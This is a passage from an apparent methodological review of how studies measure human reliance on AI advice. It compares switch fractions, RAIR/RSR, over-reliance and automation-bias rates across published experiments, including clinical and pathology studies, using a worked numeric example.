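Campagner and colleagues define two measures that divide by the number of recommendations instead of the number of disagreements. *Dominance strength*, which they also call the switch rate, includes every change of answer after advice. *Deference strength* includes only changes to the advised answer. They note that other researchers call deference strength the switch fraction, although their own review of earlier measures defines the switch fraction per disagreement. In the worked example, every change is to the advised answer, so both measures equal 96/1,000, or 9.6%, while the switch fraction per disagreement is 36.9%.

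One objection to dividing switches by initial disagreements is that the resulting rates are harder to interpret than rates over all trials and have wider confidence intervals. The intervals are wider because fewer trials enter the calculation. But the rate over all trials is also hard to interpret, because it is the share of trials with an initial disagreement multiplied by the fraction of those disagreements that end in a switch.

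In the earlier case of two judges who are each right 95% of the time, only 9.5% of trials are disagreements, so a person who switches after every disagreement has a switch rate per recommendation of 9.5%. The person in the worked example has a rate of 9.6%, despite switching after little more than a third of disagreements. A hospital can use the rate per recommendation to estimate how many diagnoses in a thousand will change once it installs an aid, but the rate is a poor measure of how readily its doctors defer.

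Zhang and colleagues use the name "switch percentage" for a third quantity. In half of the conditions of their first experiment, participants made their own guess and then chose whether to delegate the decision to the model without ever seeing its prediction. The researchers divided these delegations by all trials, whereas in the other conditions they divided switches by disagreements. Delegating does not always change the answer. If the person in the worked example delegated 300 trials at random, the answer would change on only about 78 of them. The researchers put both percentages into one analysis and found no significant difference between showing and hiding the prediction (p = 0.643). That result is hard to interpret because the two percentages have different denominators.

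### An experiment on disclosing the aid's quality

A paper's wording may leave its denominator unclear. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, tested whether people follow a poor aid less when they know how poor it is. Their 545 American participants read transcripts of a 1950s television game show in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person, and guessed which one was telling the truth. After five guesses, participants learned that an AI had also guessed, and for each transcript they submitted either their own guess or the AI's. The AI's guesses came from GPT-4, a leading model at the time. The researchers selected transcripts so that GPT-4 was right on one, two or three of the five, and told about half the participants its score.

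| AI's score | Switches per decision, score hidden | Switches per decision, score disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 21.5% | 13.6% |
| 2 of 5 | 24.3% | 17.1% |
| 3 of 5 | 24.9% | 22.9% |

Disclosing the AI's score significantly reduced switching to the two weaker AIs but not to the best one. Participants who didn't know the score expected the AI to get about three of the five right, so disclosing the best AI's score only confirmed what they already thought. When the score was hidden, switching to the weakest AI lowered participants' accuracy from 30% to 25%.

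The switch rates in Bhattacharya and colleagues' table are shares of all decisions, although the paper describes the switch rate as how often participants took the AI's guess when it differed from their own. The first group made 455 decisions, and 98 switches would give the reported 21.5%. The other five rates also match whole numbers of switches out of all decisions in the group. If participants' and the AI's errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong contestants, the two would have disagreed on about two thirds of the transcripts, and the first group would have switched in roughly 33% of disagreements.

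The effect of disclosure remains after this correction. For each AI, both groups read the same transcripts and made their first guesses before learning anything about it, so they should have disagreed with it about equally often. The paper also concludes that people who didn't know the scores relied on all three AIs about equally, but this is less certain because each AI came with its own five transcripts. On the weakest AI's transcripts, participants were right only 28% of the time, worse than guessing at random. Perhaps the same contestants fooled both the participants and GPT-4. If so, they disagreed less often on these transcripts, and participants switched in a larger share of the disagreements than the table suggests.

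### Third answers

When a question has more than two options, researchers must decide how to treat changes to a third answer, one that is neither the person's first answer nor the aid's. Suppose someone disagrees with the aid on 100 four-option questions. They keep their own answer on 60, adopt the aid's on 30 and change to a third answer on 10. The standard switch fraction is 30%, which treats the 10 third answers as if the person had kept their first answer. Counting every change, as dominance strength does, gives 40 changes. Excluding the third answers gives 30/90, or 33.3%.

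None of these versions is wrong, but switching to a third answer is different from keeping the first one. A diagnostic program may convince a doctor that her first diagnosis was mistaken without convincing her that its own is right. *The explanation makes sense* (2026), a study in which people classified news with the help of explanations from a GPT model, similarly concludes that explanations can influence a decision without moving the person directly to the model's label. The safest approach is to report the shares of disagreements in which people keep their answer, adopt the aid's, or choose a third, since readers can then calculate whichever version they need.

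Another approach is to classify changes by how good the new choice is. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), participants rated several options before and after interacting with an AI agent, and the researchers treated the highest-rated option as the choice. They coded a move from a harmful option to the best one as a positive shift, and a move from one harmful option to another as a negative shift. This coding suits a study of harm, but it doesn't record whether the agent recommended the new choice, which is also needed to measure reliance.

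A similar problem arises with the eight patterns that Campagner and colleagues use, which record only whether the initial decision, the advice and the final decision were each right or wrong. They define the patterns for two options. With four options, when both decisions and the advice were wrong, the person may have kept their initial answer, adopted the aid's wrong answer or chosen another wrong answer.

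Some experiments don't allow a third answer. Bhattacharya and colleagues let participants choose only between their own guess and the AI's, although there were three contestants. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants could revise a judgment about an image only when the AI's answer differed from theirs, and only by switching to the AI's. This makes switches unambiguous to count, but a participant who comes to think both answers are wrong still has to submit one of them.

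### People who leave an agreement

The last two designs also prevent people from abandoning an answer that the aid has just confirmed. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) allowed this, but left these cases out of its later analysis because there were so few. The switch fraction always leaves them out.

But even a low rate of abandoning initial agreements can produce a fair number of changes, because agreements usually far outnumber disagreements. If the person in the worked example abandoned 3% of the 740 initial agreements, that would add 22 changes to the 96 switches. The switch fraction would stay at 36.9%, while dominance strength would rise from 9.6% to 11.8%. A study can report these departures separately, as a fraction of the initial agreements. Dropping them without reporting their number hides a useful warning sign, because frequent departures suggest that participants were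 misreading the screen, answering carelessly or deliberately going against the aid.

### Reliance that leaves no switch

A radiologist who is unsure of a benign reading may become sure of it when the aid agrees and decide against a biopsy she would otherwise have ordered. The switch fraction excludes this trial because her initial reading matched the aid's.

Confidence ratings can show part of this effect. In *More Isn't Always Better*, participants rated their confidence from 0 to 6 before and after the advice. When five AI advisers were unanimous, mean confidence rose by 0.34 to 0.49 points, depending on the task. When the advisers split three to two, it fell by 0.62 points on one task and 0.41 on another, with no significant change on the third. These averages combine trials where the advice confirmed the participant's answer with trials where the advice contradicted it, and the two presumably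 push confidence in opposite directions. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* separately tracks changes in confidence for people whose answer the aid confirmed and for people who kept their answer after the aid contradicted it.

A person may also decide to rely on the aid before giving a first answer. Participants who know that advice will follow every question can save time by clicking anything and then copying the aid. Suppose the person in the worked example does this on 200 of the 1,000 trials and behaves as before on the rest. The random clicks disagree with the aid 100 times, and each disagreement ends in a switch. The other 800 trials contribute about 208 disagreements and 77 switches. The switch fraction rises from 36.9% to 57%. The person is relying on the aid more, but the fraction no longer measures how they weigh advice against their own judgment, because they had made no judgment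 on a third of the disagreements.

One check for careless first answers is to compare the accuracy of initial decisions with the accuracy of people working without an aid. In this example, initial accuracy would drop from 80% to 74%. *More Isn't Always Better* used tasks on which people working alone get 60–70% right, and its participants' initial decisions were right 64% of the time, so there is little sign of carelessness. Bhattacharya and colleagues avoided the problem by not mentioning the AI until participants had made all their first guesses.

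The time people spend on a first answer is weaker evidence. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants switched in 42.9% of disagreements, and a doubling of the time spent on the first decision was associated with an 18% lower likelihood of switching. Either quick, careless answers or a tendency to defend answers that took effort would produce this pattern, and the timing data can't distinguish the two.

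### Changes that a second look would have caused

The switch fraction can also overstate reliance, because people sometimes change an answer just from looking at the case again. A radiologist may spot a shadow that she missed, and a participant in an online study may correct a misclick. If the aid is usually right, many of these corrections will happen to match its answer. The person in the worked example is wrong on 20% of all trials but on 69% of the disagreements (180 of 260). A careful second look at those 260 cases would reveal many errors, and with two options the experiment would count each correction as a switch to the advice.

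Measuring this requires a control condition in which people can reconsider their decision without seeing advice. The software collects an initial decision, stores the aid's recommendation without displaying it, waits as long as it would in the advice condition and asks for a final decision. The researchers then calculate the switch fraction against the hidden recommendation. Suppose that in this condition the person in the worked example switches to the hidden recommendation on 26 of the 260 disagreements, or 10%. Seeing the advice then accounts for 26.9 of the 36.9 percentage points, or about 70 of the 96 switches.

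The software should decide at random whether to show the advice, and only after the person has given an initial decision, because people who expect advice may answer the first question differently from people who don't. When the advice is hidden, researchers should measure how often people switch in the cases where they disagreed with it, not how often they switch overall. If the same person switched in 7 of the 740 cases of agreement as well as in 26 cases of disagreement, the overall rate would be 3.3%, and subtracting it would attribute too many switches to the advice. Even a well-designed control gives only an average, so it can't identify which 70 switches the advice caused.

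Experiments with people that include such a control seem to be rare. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) has a loosely similar one. Participants judged whether AI-generated plans and drafts were ready to use, and could later revise their ratings. Some first worked through prompts designed to make them think critically about the plan, and one group got no prompts. The group without prompts revised least often, and the group whose prompts concerned the plan's assumptions revised significantly more (p = 0.03), though the effect was small. This comparison attributes to the prompts only the revisions beyond those that happen without them. But the participants were rating an AI's work and hadn't given an answer of their own for the AI to contradict, so the study can't supply a baseline for switching.

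*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) includes a true second-look baseline, but its subjects are language models. A model answered a question and then received a second prompt with advice that matched its answer, advice that opposed it, or no advice. In the baseline condition, which had no advice, the second prompt also hid the first answer. Any change in that condition comes from random variation in the model's output and its sensitivity to small differences in the prompt. Researchers can't hide a person's first answer this way, because people remember what they said a few seconds ago and probably tend to repeat it. Rates from language models therefore can't substitute for a human control.

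In a study with no control, the rate at which people switch answers after the aid agrees with them gives a rough idea of how often answers change for reasons other than the advice. With two options, a person who makes such a switch isn't following the advice. The rate probably understates how often people would change their answers on disagreements if they only took a second look, because agreement discourages second thoughts and because the aid and the person tend to agree on easier cases.

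### Which trials end in disagreement

Disagreements are more common for weaker judges and on harder cases, so they are not a random sample of trials. With an aid that is right 90% of the time, a specialist who is right 90% of the time disagrees on 18% of cases, and a trainee who is right 60% of the time disagrees on 42%. If each sees 1,000 cases, the trainee accounts for 420 of the 600 disagreements. If the specialist switches in 20% of disagreements and the trainee in 50%, pooling all the disagreements gives a switch fraction of 41%, while averaging the two people's fractions gives 35%. Yin and colleagues calculated the fraction separately for each participant, which stops the weakest participants from dominating the result.

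Difficulty affects how often people disagree with an aid and how often they then switch. Bhattacharya and colleagues found that participants were more likely to switch on transcripts they considered difficult, and less likely when they were confident in their first guess. A set of hard cases will therefore tend to produce a higher switch fraction than a set of easy ones, even with the same people and the same aid. Lu and Yin measured reliance on cases that people in their pilot study had felt unsure about, to give any effect the best chance of appearing. This choice doesn't undermine their comparisons between groups, but their switch fractions would probably be lower on an ordinary mix of cases.

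A different aid also produces a different set of disagreements. The person in the worked example switches in 40% of disagreements when the aid is right and 30% when it is wrong. Suppose they keep these habits with an aid that is right only 60% of the time. They now disagree with it on 440 cases, and the aid is wrong on 320 of them. They switch 144 times, so their switch fraction falls from 36.9% to 32.7%, although they respond to right and wrong advice just as before.

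*More Isn't Always Better* reports a recent experiment in which participants in Japan made 50 yes/no predictions about people's incomes, criminal reoffending or speed-dating decisions. They answered each question, read advice from one, three or five AI models with a short explanation from each, and answered again. Every model was right on 35 of the 50 cases, and the researchers counted the models' majority answer as the advice. The table gives mean results for two of the tasks when participants had five advisers.

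| Advisers in the majority | Reoffending: agreement | Reoffending: switching | Dating: agreement | Dating: switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.42 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.28 |

The paper's definition of the switch fraction doesn't include a denominator, but the top row shows that it must be the number of initial disagreements. If 67% of all trials had been switches, at most 27% could have been initial matches, and participants and advisers who are both usually right would match far more often than that.

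The two measures together also indicate how often participants disagreed at the start. On the reoffending task with unanimous advisers, 6% of final decisions went against the advice. If nobody left an initial agreement, these 6% are the third of disagreements in which participants held out, so they must have disagreed on about 18% of the trials and already matched the advice on the other 82%. The same calculation gives 17% for dating. When the advisers split three to two, it gives about 42% for reoffending and 54% for dating. (These are approximations, because the published figures are averages across participants.)

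The rows of the table describe quite different sets of trials because the level of consensus depended on how the five models voted on each case and was not assigned by the researchers. Unanimous advice was more often right, so a participant who disagreed with all five models was probably more likely to be wrong than one who disagreed with three, and so more likely to reach the models' answer on a second look.

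On the reoffending task, participants' initial confidence was nearly the same at all three levels of consensus (3.57, 3.61 and 3.54), so they didn't find the unanimous cases noticeably harder before seeing the advice. The switch fraction still rose from 0.21 to 0.67. Selection could still explain some of the increase, but a threefold rise suggests that unanimity itself made people switch more.

The same study compared panel sizes. On the reoffending task, mean agreement was significantly higher with five advisers (0.85) than with one (0.80). The switch fraction was also higher with five (0.40 compared with 0.33), but not significantly, and the researchers concluded that reliance had not increased. These figures imply that participants initially disagreed with a single adviser on about 30% of trials and with the majority of five on about 25%. That difference alone would raise the agreement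 fraction by about three points, so most of the five-point rise probably doesn't reflect greater reliance. The rest could be a real increase in switching, but the groups of 28 and 27 people were too small to confirm or rule this out.

Researchers can also directly control how often the assistant disagrees with participants. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), with 420 psychology students, the assistant's answers depended on the participant's own, so that it agreed with every participant on two of four introductory questions and disagreed on the other two. One version of the assistant always argued for the correct answer, so it contradicted participants only when they were wrong. The other never argued for the correct answer, so it contradicted them only when they were right.

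For the final question, the software picked the question that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the assistant argued for a wrong answer. This puts everyone in a similar position when the disagreement occurs. The switch rate therefore applies to people who are right and nearly certain, whom an ordinary accurate aid would seldom contradict.

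## Switching to a wrong answer, and other splits by correctness

In the worked example, 72 of the 96 switches to the aid's answer correct a mistake, and the other 24 replace a right answer with a wrong one. The switch fraction counts both kinds alike. Researchers who want to separate them have to choose a denominator, and depending on that choice, this person would score 2.4%, 9.2%, 30% or 44% under published definitions of over-reliance and automation bias.

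### Eight patterns, three sets of labels

The initial decision, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which makes eight patterns. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) lists them with the labels used by three groups of researchers, and Raees and Papangelis have a nearly identical table in their review. The version below adds the number of trials from the worked example.

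| Initial decision | Advice | Final decision | Trials | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 20 | over-reliance | no label | detrimental reliance |
| wrong | wrong | right | 0 | appropriate reliance | no label | beneficial under-reliance |
| wrong | right | wrong | 108 | under-reliance | incorrect self-reliance | detrimental self-reliance |
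| wrong | right | right | 72 | appropriate reliance | correct AI reliance | beneficial over-reliance |
| right | wrong | wrong | 24 | over-reliance | incorrect AI reliance | detrimental over-reliance |
| right | wrong | right | 56 | appropriate reliance | correct self-reliance | beneficial self-reliance |
| right | right | wrong | 0 | under-reliance | no label | detrimental under-reliance |
| right | right | right | 720 | appropriate reliance | no label | beneficial reliance |

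The traditional labels depend only on the advice and the final decision. A wrong final answer is over-reliance if the advice was wrong and under-reliance if the advice was right, and any right final answer is appropriate reliance. Researchers can therefore use these labels under a concurrent protocol, but Casolin and colleagues object that the labels then can't separate reliance from independent agreement. In the worked example, 848 trials are labeled appropriate reliance, and on 720 of those the person had the right answer before seeing the advice.

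Schemmer and colleagues introduced the appropriateness view in 2023. It labels only the four patterns in which either the person's first answer or the aid's answer is right, but not both. On those trials, the person's choice between the two answers decides whether the final answer is right.

The dominance view, which Cabitza and colleagues also proposed in 2023, concerns how strongly a technology influences people's decisions and whether that influence helps or harms them. It labels all eight patterns, but it gives some familiar words unusual meanings. "Over-reliance" here means giving up one's own answer for the aid's, even if the aid is right, so the 72 corrections in the worked example are "beneficial over-reliance". Under the other two views, the same 72 trials count as good behaviour. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 10 take the traditional view, 10 the appropriateness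 view and 2 the dominance view, so readers have to check what a paper means by "over-reliance".

### RAIR and RSR

Schemmer and colleagues turned their four patterns into two rates, one for right advice and one for wrong advice:

*relative AI reliance (RAIR)* = trials on which the person gives up a wrong answer for right advice ÷ all trials with a wrong initial decision and right advice

*relative self-reliance (RSR)* = trials on which the person keeps a right answer despite wrong advice ÷ all trials with a right initial decision and wrong advice

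In the worked example, RAIR is 72/180, or 40%, and RSR is 56/80, or 70%. Higher is better for both. But someone who adopts every recommendation has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, and someone who ignores the aid has the reverse, so neither rate means much without the other.

According to Casolin and colleagues, Schemmer and colleagues found a higher RAIR among people who saw which features had contributed to a recommendation than among people who saw no explanation, but no significant difference in RSR. A higher switch fraction alone could have meant that the explanations made people more willing to follow the aid whether it was right or wrong. The two rates suggest that people mainly followed more of the right advice, though the non-significant difference in RSR doesn't rule out that they also accepted more wrong advice.

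The traditional and appropriateness views can give opposite impressions of the same person. In the worked example, the aid is wrong on 100 trials and the person ends up wrong on 44 of them, so traditional over-reliance is 44%. The aid is right on 900 trials and the person rejects its answer on 108, so traditional under-reliance is 12%. By these figures, the person's main problem is following the aid too much. On the appropriateness view, the main problem is following it too little, because the person keeps 60% of the wrong answers that the aid could have corrected and gives up only 30% of the right answers that it contradicts. Traditional under-reliance is low because its denominator includes 720 trials on which the person was already right.

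Some studies also report *accuracy with initial disagreement*, the share of trials that end with a right answer among those where the person's first answer differed from the advice. He and colleagues use it to summarize how well people handle advice that contradicts them. In the worked example, the person was right on 80 of these 260 trials (30.8%) before the advice and on 72 + 56 = 128 (49.2%) after it, so the advice helped.

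With two options, accuracy with initial disagreement is an average of RAIR and RSR, weighted by the number of trials behind each, and those weights depend on the aid. When the same person uses the less accurate aid described earlier, which is right 60% of the time, RAIR and RSR stay at 40% and 70%, but RSR applies to 320 trials and RAIR to only 120. Accuracy with initial disagreement therefore rises to 61.8%. The person seems to handle disagreements better, but the advice now lowers their accuracy on those trials, which was 72.7% before they saw it.

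The dominance view uses odds ratios. In Casolin and colleagues' version, "automation bias" is the odds that a trial ends with a right answer given up for wrong advice, divided by the odds that it ends with a right answer kept against wrong advice. Both odds are over all trials, so the worked example gives (24/976) ÷ (56/944), or 0.41. A value above 1 would mean that the person gave up right answers more often than they kept them when the advice was wrong. A second ratio, "detrimental algorithmic aversion", divides the odds of keeping a wrong answer against right advice by the odds of correcting a wrong answer after right advice, and comes to 1.56. These values are close to the simple ratios 24/56 and 108/72, so they add little to RSR and RAIR.

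### What to divide the wrong switches by

Researchers can report the 24 switches to wrong advice as a percentage of several different totals. The table gives each percentage for the worked example and for the same person using an aid that is right 60% of the time. The last row also counts trials on which the person and the aid were both wrong from the start.

| Denominator | Aid right 90% of the time | Aid right 60% of the time | What the rate tells a reader |
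|---|---|---|---|
| All trials | 24/1,000 = 2.4% | 96/1,000 = 9.6% | How many right answers the advice will cost per case handled |
| Initial disagreements | 24/260 = 9.2% | 96/440 = 21.8% | How often a disagreement ends with a right answer lost |
| Switches to the advice | 24/96 = 25% | 96/144 = 66.7% | How often giving way to the aid is a mistake |
| Right answers met by wrong advice | 24/80 = 30% | 96/320 = 30% | How readily the person gives up a right answer |
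| All wrong recommendations, with shared errors counted | 44/100 = 44% | 176/400 = 44% | How many of the aid's errors become final decisions |

A hospital needs the 2.4% figure to estimate how many correct diagnoses it will lose in a year. The 25% figure would interest an auditor who reviews every diagnosis that doctors changed after seeing the advice, because one in four of those changes was for the worse. Both figures depend on the aid as well as the doctors. When the aid gets worse but the doctors' habits stay the same, the rate per trial quadruples and the rate per switch rises from a quarter to two thirds.

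The 30% is 1 minus RSR, and it is the best of these figures for comparing how people respond to wrong advice. But it covers only cases that a person got right unaided. A trainee may get mostly easy cases right, where wrong advice is easy to spot, while a specialist also gets hard ones right. Whether 30% is too high depends on how much the person gains from following right advice.

The rate over disagreements is the hardest to use because it depends both on how often the aid is wrong when it disagrees with the person and on how often the person then switches to the aid's answer.

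### When both are wrong from the start

The gap between 30% and 44% comes from the 20 trials on which the person's initial answer and the aid's advice are both wrong. These trials count as over-reliance only under the traditional view.

The argument for leaving them out is that the advice didn't change the answer. A person who ignored the aid would still be wrong on 20 of the 100 cases that it gets wrong, so their traditional over-reliance rate would be 20%, which is just their own error rate. The measure also rises when people and aids find the same cases hard. Suppose the person always gives up 30% of their right answers when the advice is wrong, and accuracy stays at 80% for the person and 90% for the aid. If the person and the aid never err on the same case, traditional over-reliance is 30%. It is 65% if they both err on 50 of those 100 cases, and 100% if the person errs on all of them,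 even though the person then has no right answers to give up.

The argument for counting them is that hospitals often keep a doctor in charge of the final diagnosis to catch the aid's mistakes, and on these 20 trials the doctor catches none. The outcome for a patient with a missed tumour is the same whether the radiologist saw it and then changed her mind or never saw it.

The aid's agreement may also have discouraged the person from looking again. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites earlier research in which agreeing with an AI's conclusion made people examine its reasoning less closely. Some researchers call this confirmation bias, and *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) examines it in pathology. If the aid's agreement stopped the person in the worked example from taking a second look that would have corrected 2 of the 20 shared errors, the advice caused those 2 errors. The hidden-advice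 condition described earlier could measure this effect.

On balance, the shared errors should count as aid errors that the person failed to catch, but they are poor evidence of reliance. A standard sequential protocol cannot separate the 2 errors caused by the advice from the 18 that would have happened anyway. If a study reports the 24 and the 20 separately, readers can calculate either rate. Researchers who have not recorded initial decisions need a control group to estimate the split.

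### Different wrong answers

With more than two options, a person and an aid can both be wrong and still disagree. A doctor might suspect bronchitis and a diagnostic program might suggest asthma when the patient has pneumonia. If the doctor then adopts the program's answer, she has followed wrong advice but hasn't given up a right answer, so the trial counts toward neither RAIR nor RSR.

Trials on which the participant and the aid give different wrong answers can make up a good share of the disagreements. On the four-option questions that He and colleagues used, the aid was right two thirds of the time. Suppose a participant is right on half of 1,000 such questions, and that the participant's and the aid's errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. Only the aid is right on 333 questions, and only the participant on 167. Both are wrong on another 167, and they choose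 different wrong options on about 111 of those. RAIR and RSR therefore leave out about 111 of the 611 disagreements, or 18%.

The switch fraction does include those 111 trials. If a new display led the participant to adopt the aid's wrong answer on more of them, the switch fraction would rise while RAIR and RSR stayed the same. Accuracy with initial disagreement wouldn't change either, but its denominator includes the 111 trials, which the participant can get right only by finding a third answer. A participant who always sided with whichever party was right would therefore score only 82% on this measure.

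A switch from one wrong answer to another can matter when some errors do more harm than others. In medicine, one wrong diagnosis may lead to a needless cough syrup and another to a needless operation, and sorting answers into right and wrong doesn't capture this difference. Leaving these switches out seems reasonable for a logic question, where every wrong option is equally bad.

Extra options also change the meaning of a low RSR, because a person who abandons a right answer may have moved to a third answer rather than the advised one. The label "negative AI reliance", used by He and colleagues, covers this pattern whichever wrong answer the person chooses. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the original definitions from Schemmer and colleagues, which also depend only on whether the final decision is right. To count how often people adopt wrong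 advice, researchers have to compare the final answer with the advice.

### Negative consultations

Researchers studying clinical decision support (software that advises doctors on diagnoses and prescriptions) were counting right-to-wrong changes well before the recent AI experiments. They treat each use of the system as a consultation. A *positive consultation* changes the clinician's decision from wrong to right, and a *negative consultation* changes it from right to wrong.

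*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed research on people's tendency to over-rely on automated systems. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) credits that review with proposing to measure automation bias by negative consultations, in which a person gives up a correct decision for a system's wrong advice. The later paper lists five healthcare studies of negative consultations from the review, published between 1999 and 2006, and gives the range of reported rates as 6% to 11%. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a similar study, in which clinicians using a diagnostic system made this kind of switch in 6% of cases.

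The count of switches from a right answer to a wrong one covers errors of commission, in which someone acts on wrong output, but not errors of omission, in which someone overlooks a problem because the system failed to flag it. A radiologist who reads a scan with the aid's marks already on it can make an omission error without first having reached the right answer.

Goddard tested the idea with general practitioners in Britain's National Health Service for her doctoral thesis, *Automation bias and prescribing decision support* (2012). Experts in prescribing helped develop 20 simulated cases, half of medium difficulty and half hard. Each of 26 doctors prescribed for every case in an online simulator, before and after seeing advice, which gave 520 decisions. The advice was right 70% of the time, and Goddard randomised the order of the cases and which ones came with wrong advice. She dropped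 a planned test of time pressure because too few doctors responded.

The doctors were right on 50.4% of cases before the advice and 58.3% after it. They changed from wrong to right on 13.1% of cases and from right to wrong on 5.2%, or 27 cases. The 5.2% is Goddard's rate of automation bias, and it is low because its denominator includes the many cases on which no such error could occur. The advice was wrong on about 156 cases, and because Goddard assigned it at random, the doctors should have started with the right answer on about half of those, or 79. If all 27 changes followed wrong advice, the doctors gave up roughly a third of the right answers that it contradicted. The same reasoning gives a RAIR of about 38%, since the doctors made 68 changes from wrong to right and should have started with the wrong answer on about 180 of the cases where the advice was right. These doctors therefore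 behaved much like the person in the worked example, whose rate of right-to-wrong changes per trial is less than half as high because the aid there is wrong less often.

The same problem affects the range of 6% to 11%. If Goddard's system had been wrong on 10% of cases instead of 30%, the same behaviour would have produced a rate of about 1.7%. Rates per case from different specialties can't show which doctors are more easily misled unless the systems were wrong equally often.

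Goddard also found that less experienced doctors switched more often but did not have a higher rate of automation bias. There was about one such error per doctor, so the study had little chance of detecting a difference, and she notes that the low number made the rate hard to analyse. She also reports a significant correlation between switching and automation bias errors. Part of this correlation follows from the definitions, because each of these errors is also a switch, or at least a change of answer.

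### A recent count in pathology

Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, applied the older measure to an AI model. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, then did so again two weeks later with the model's estimate on the screen. The researchers used a threshold of 25%, the level needed for one type of DNA test, and counted an estimate as right if it fell on the same side of the threshold as the true value.

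The experts made 560 estimates with the AI. In 67 of them they switched to the AI's side of the threshold, 29 times for the better and 38 for the worse. Rosbach and colleagues divide the 38 by all 560 estimates and report an automation bias rate of about 7%, but the 38 make up 57% of the switches. The experts would have had slightly more estimates on the correct side of the threshold if they had never switched. Yet their estimates were closer to the truth on average with the AI than without it. This is possible because a large improvement, such as from 60% to 45%, can leave an estimate on the same side of the threshold, while a small change for the worse, such as from 27% to 23%, can cross it.

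That last example also shows a weakness in the design. The researchers left two weeks between the readings so that the experts would not remember the images, but people who estimate a quantity twice seldom give the same figure. An expert who answered 27% the first time could easily answer 23% the second time without any advice. If the true value was 30% and the AI's figure was 20%, this change would count as a negative consultation. The study did not include a second unaided reading of the same images, which would have shown how often this happens. The 7% therefore probably overestimates the errors that the AI caused.

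Half of the aided estimates had a ten-second countdown. Negative consultations occurred in 19 of 280 estimates with the countdown and 19 of 280 without. The errors were larger under time pressure, averaging 27.8 percentage points from the truth compared with 19.4. Rosbach and colleagues take this as a sign that time pressure makes automation bias more severe, but with 19 errors in each group and standard deviations of about 21 and 17, the difference could easily be chance.

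### Over-reliance in current papers

Current papers still use different denominators. *Adjust for Trust* counts only trials on which the person's initial answer differs from the advice. Its over-reliance rate is the share of wrong-advice trials on which the person switches to the advice, and its under-reliance rate is the share of right-advice trials on which the person doesn't switch. In the worked example, these rates would be 30% (1 minus RSR) and 60% (1 minus RAIR).

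The over-reliance rate means something slightly different in each of the study's two tasks. Laypeople answered science questions with two options, so anyone who disagreed with wrong advice had the right answer. Doctors chose among four diagnoses, so a doctor could disagree with a wrong recommendation and still be wrong. The doctors were right on 74% of cases unaided, and the simulated assistant picked its wrong answers at random. On that basis, doctors would have been wrong in about 19% of their disagreements with wrong advice. The paper reports that doctors accepted 26% of the assistant's misdiagnoses when their trust in it was high and 8% when it was lower. Some of those acceptances probably replaced one wrong diagnosis with another, especially since doctors who are wrong are often unsure. The under-reliance rates don't have this problem, because a doctor who disagrees with right advice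 must be wrong. Doctors rejected 68% of correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance in two ways in one paper. Their table of patterns includes the trials on which the person and the aid both start out wrong, which leads to the 44%. The formula in their appendix counts only the right answers that people changed to wrong ones because of the advice, and divides them by all initial disagreements, which gives 9.2%. Their formula for under-reliance has the same denominator and gives 108/260, or 41.5%. If there are two options and people never abandon an answer that initially matched the advice, these two rates and accuracy with initial disagreement add up to 100%.

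*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* divides by all trials with wrong advice, as the traditional view does. Participants overrode the wrong advice on 40.0% of those trials when it came without an explanation and on 37.7% when it came with one, a difference that could well be chance (p = 0.515). They therefore followed wrong advice about 60% of the time. This doesn't necessarily mean that they over-relied more than the most trusting doctors in *Adjust for Trust*, whose rate was 26%, because the 60% includes cases that participants would have got wrong without any advice, while the 26% excludes every case on which the doctor had already given the assistant's wrong answer.

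## Estimating reliance when no initial answer was recorded

Researchers need to know what people would have answered without advice to tell whether wrong advice caused a mistake or the person would have made it anyway. They can ask for an answer before showing the advice, but asking may change how people respond to the advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* assumes that the person's own prediction is available.

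*Does More Advice Help?* (2024) studies how second opinions from peers affect people's use of an AI's recommendations. It shows participants the AI's advice from the start because many real workplaces do, so it measures over-reliance as the chance that a decision matches wrong advice. In the worked example, this rate is 44%, which includes the 20% that the person would have matched anyway. Researchers can estimate that 20% by having other people judge the same cases without advice.

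### How asking first changes the answers

Early experiments on asking people for their own answer before showing them advice had mixed results. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) describes three, all with laypeople. Asking first slightly improved predictions in one and reduced reliance on wrong advice in another. The third found no difference. Fogliato and colleagues instead tested 19 veterinary radiologists who worked for Mars, a pet healthcare company.

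Each radiologist examined X-rays of 40 dogs and marked 33 possible findings as present or absent. An AI model estimated the probability of each finding and flagged those at 60% or above. Eleven radiologists saw this output together with the X-ray. The other eight marked all 33 findings first, then saw the output and could revise their answers.

The final answers matched the AI on 91% of findings when the output was visible from the start and on 89% when the radiologists answered first (p = 0.04, one-sided). On findings the AI flagged, the rates were 71% and 65%. Overall agreement was high partly because the AI flagged only 11% of findings and every answer on the form started as "no", so a radiologist who left the form untouched would have agreed with the AI on 89% of findings.

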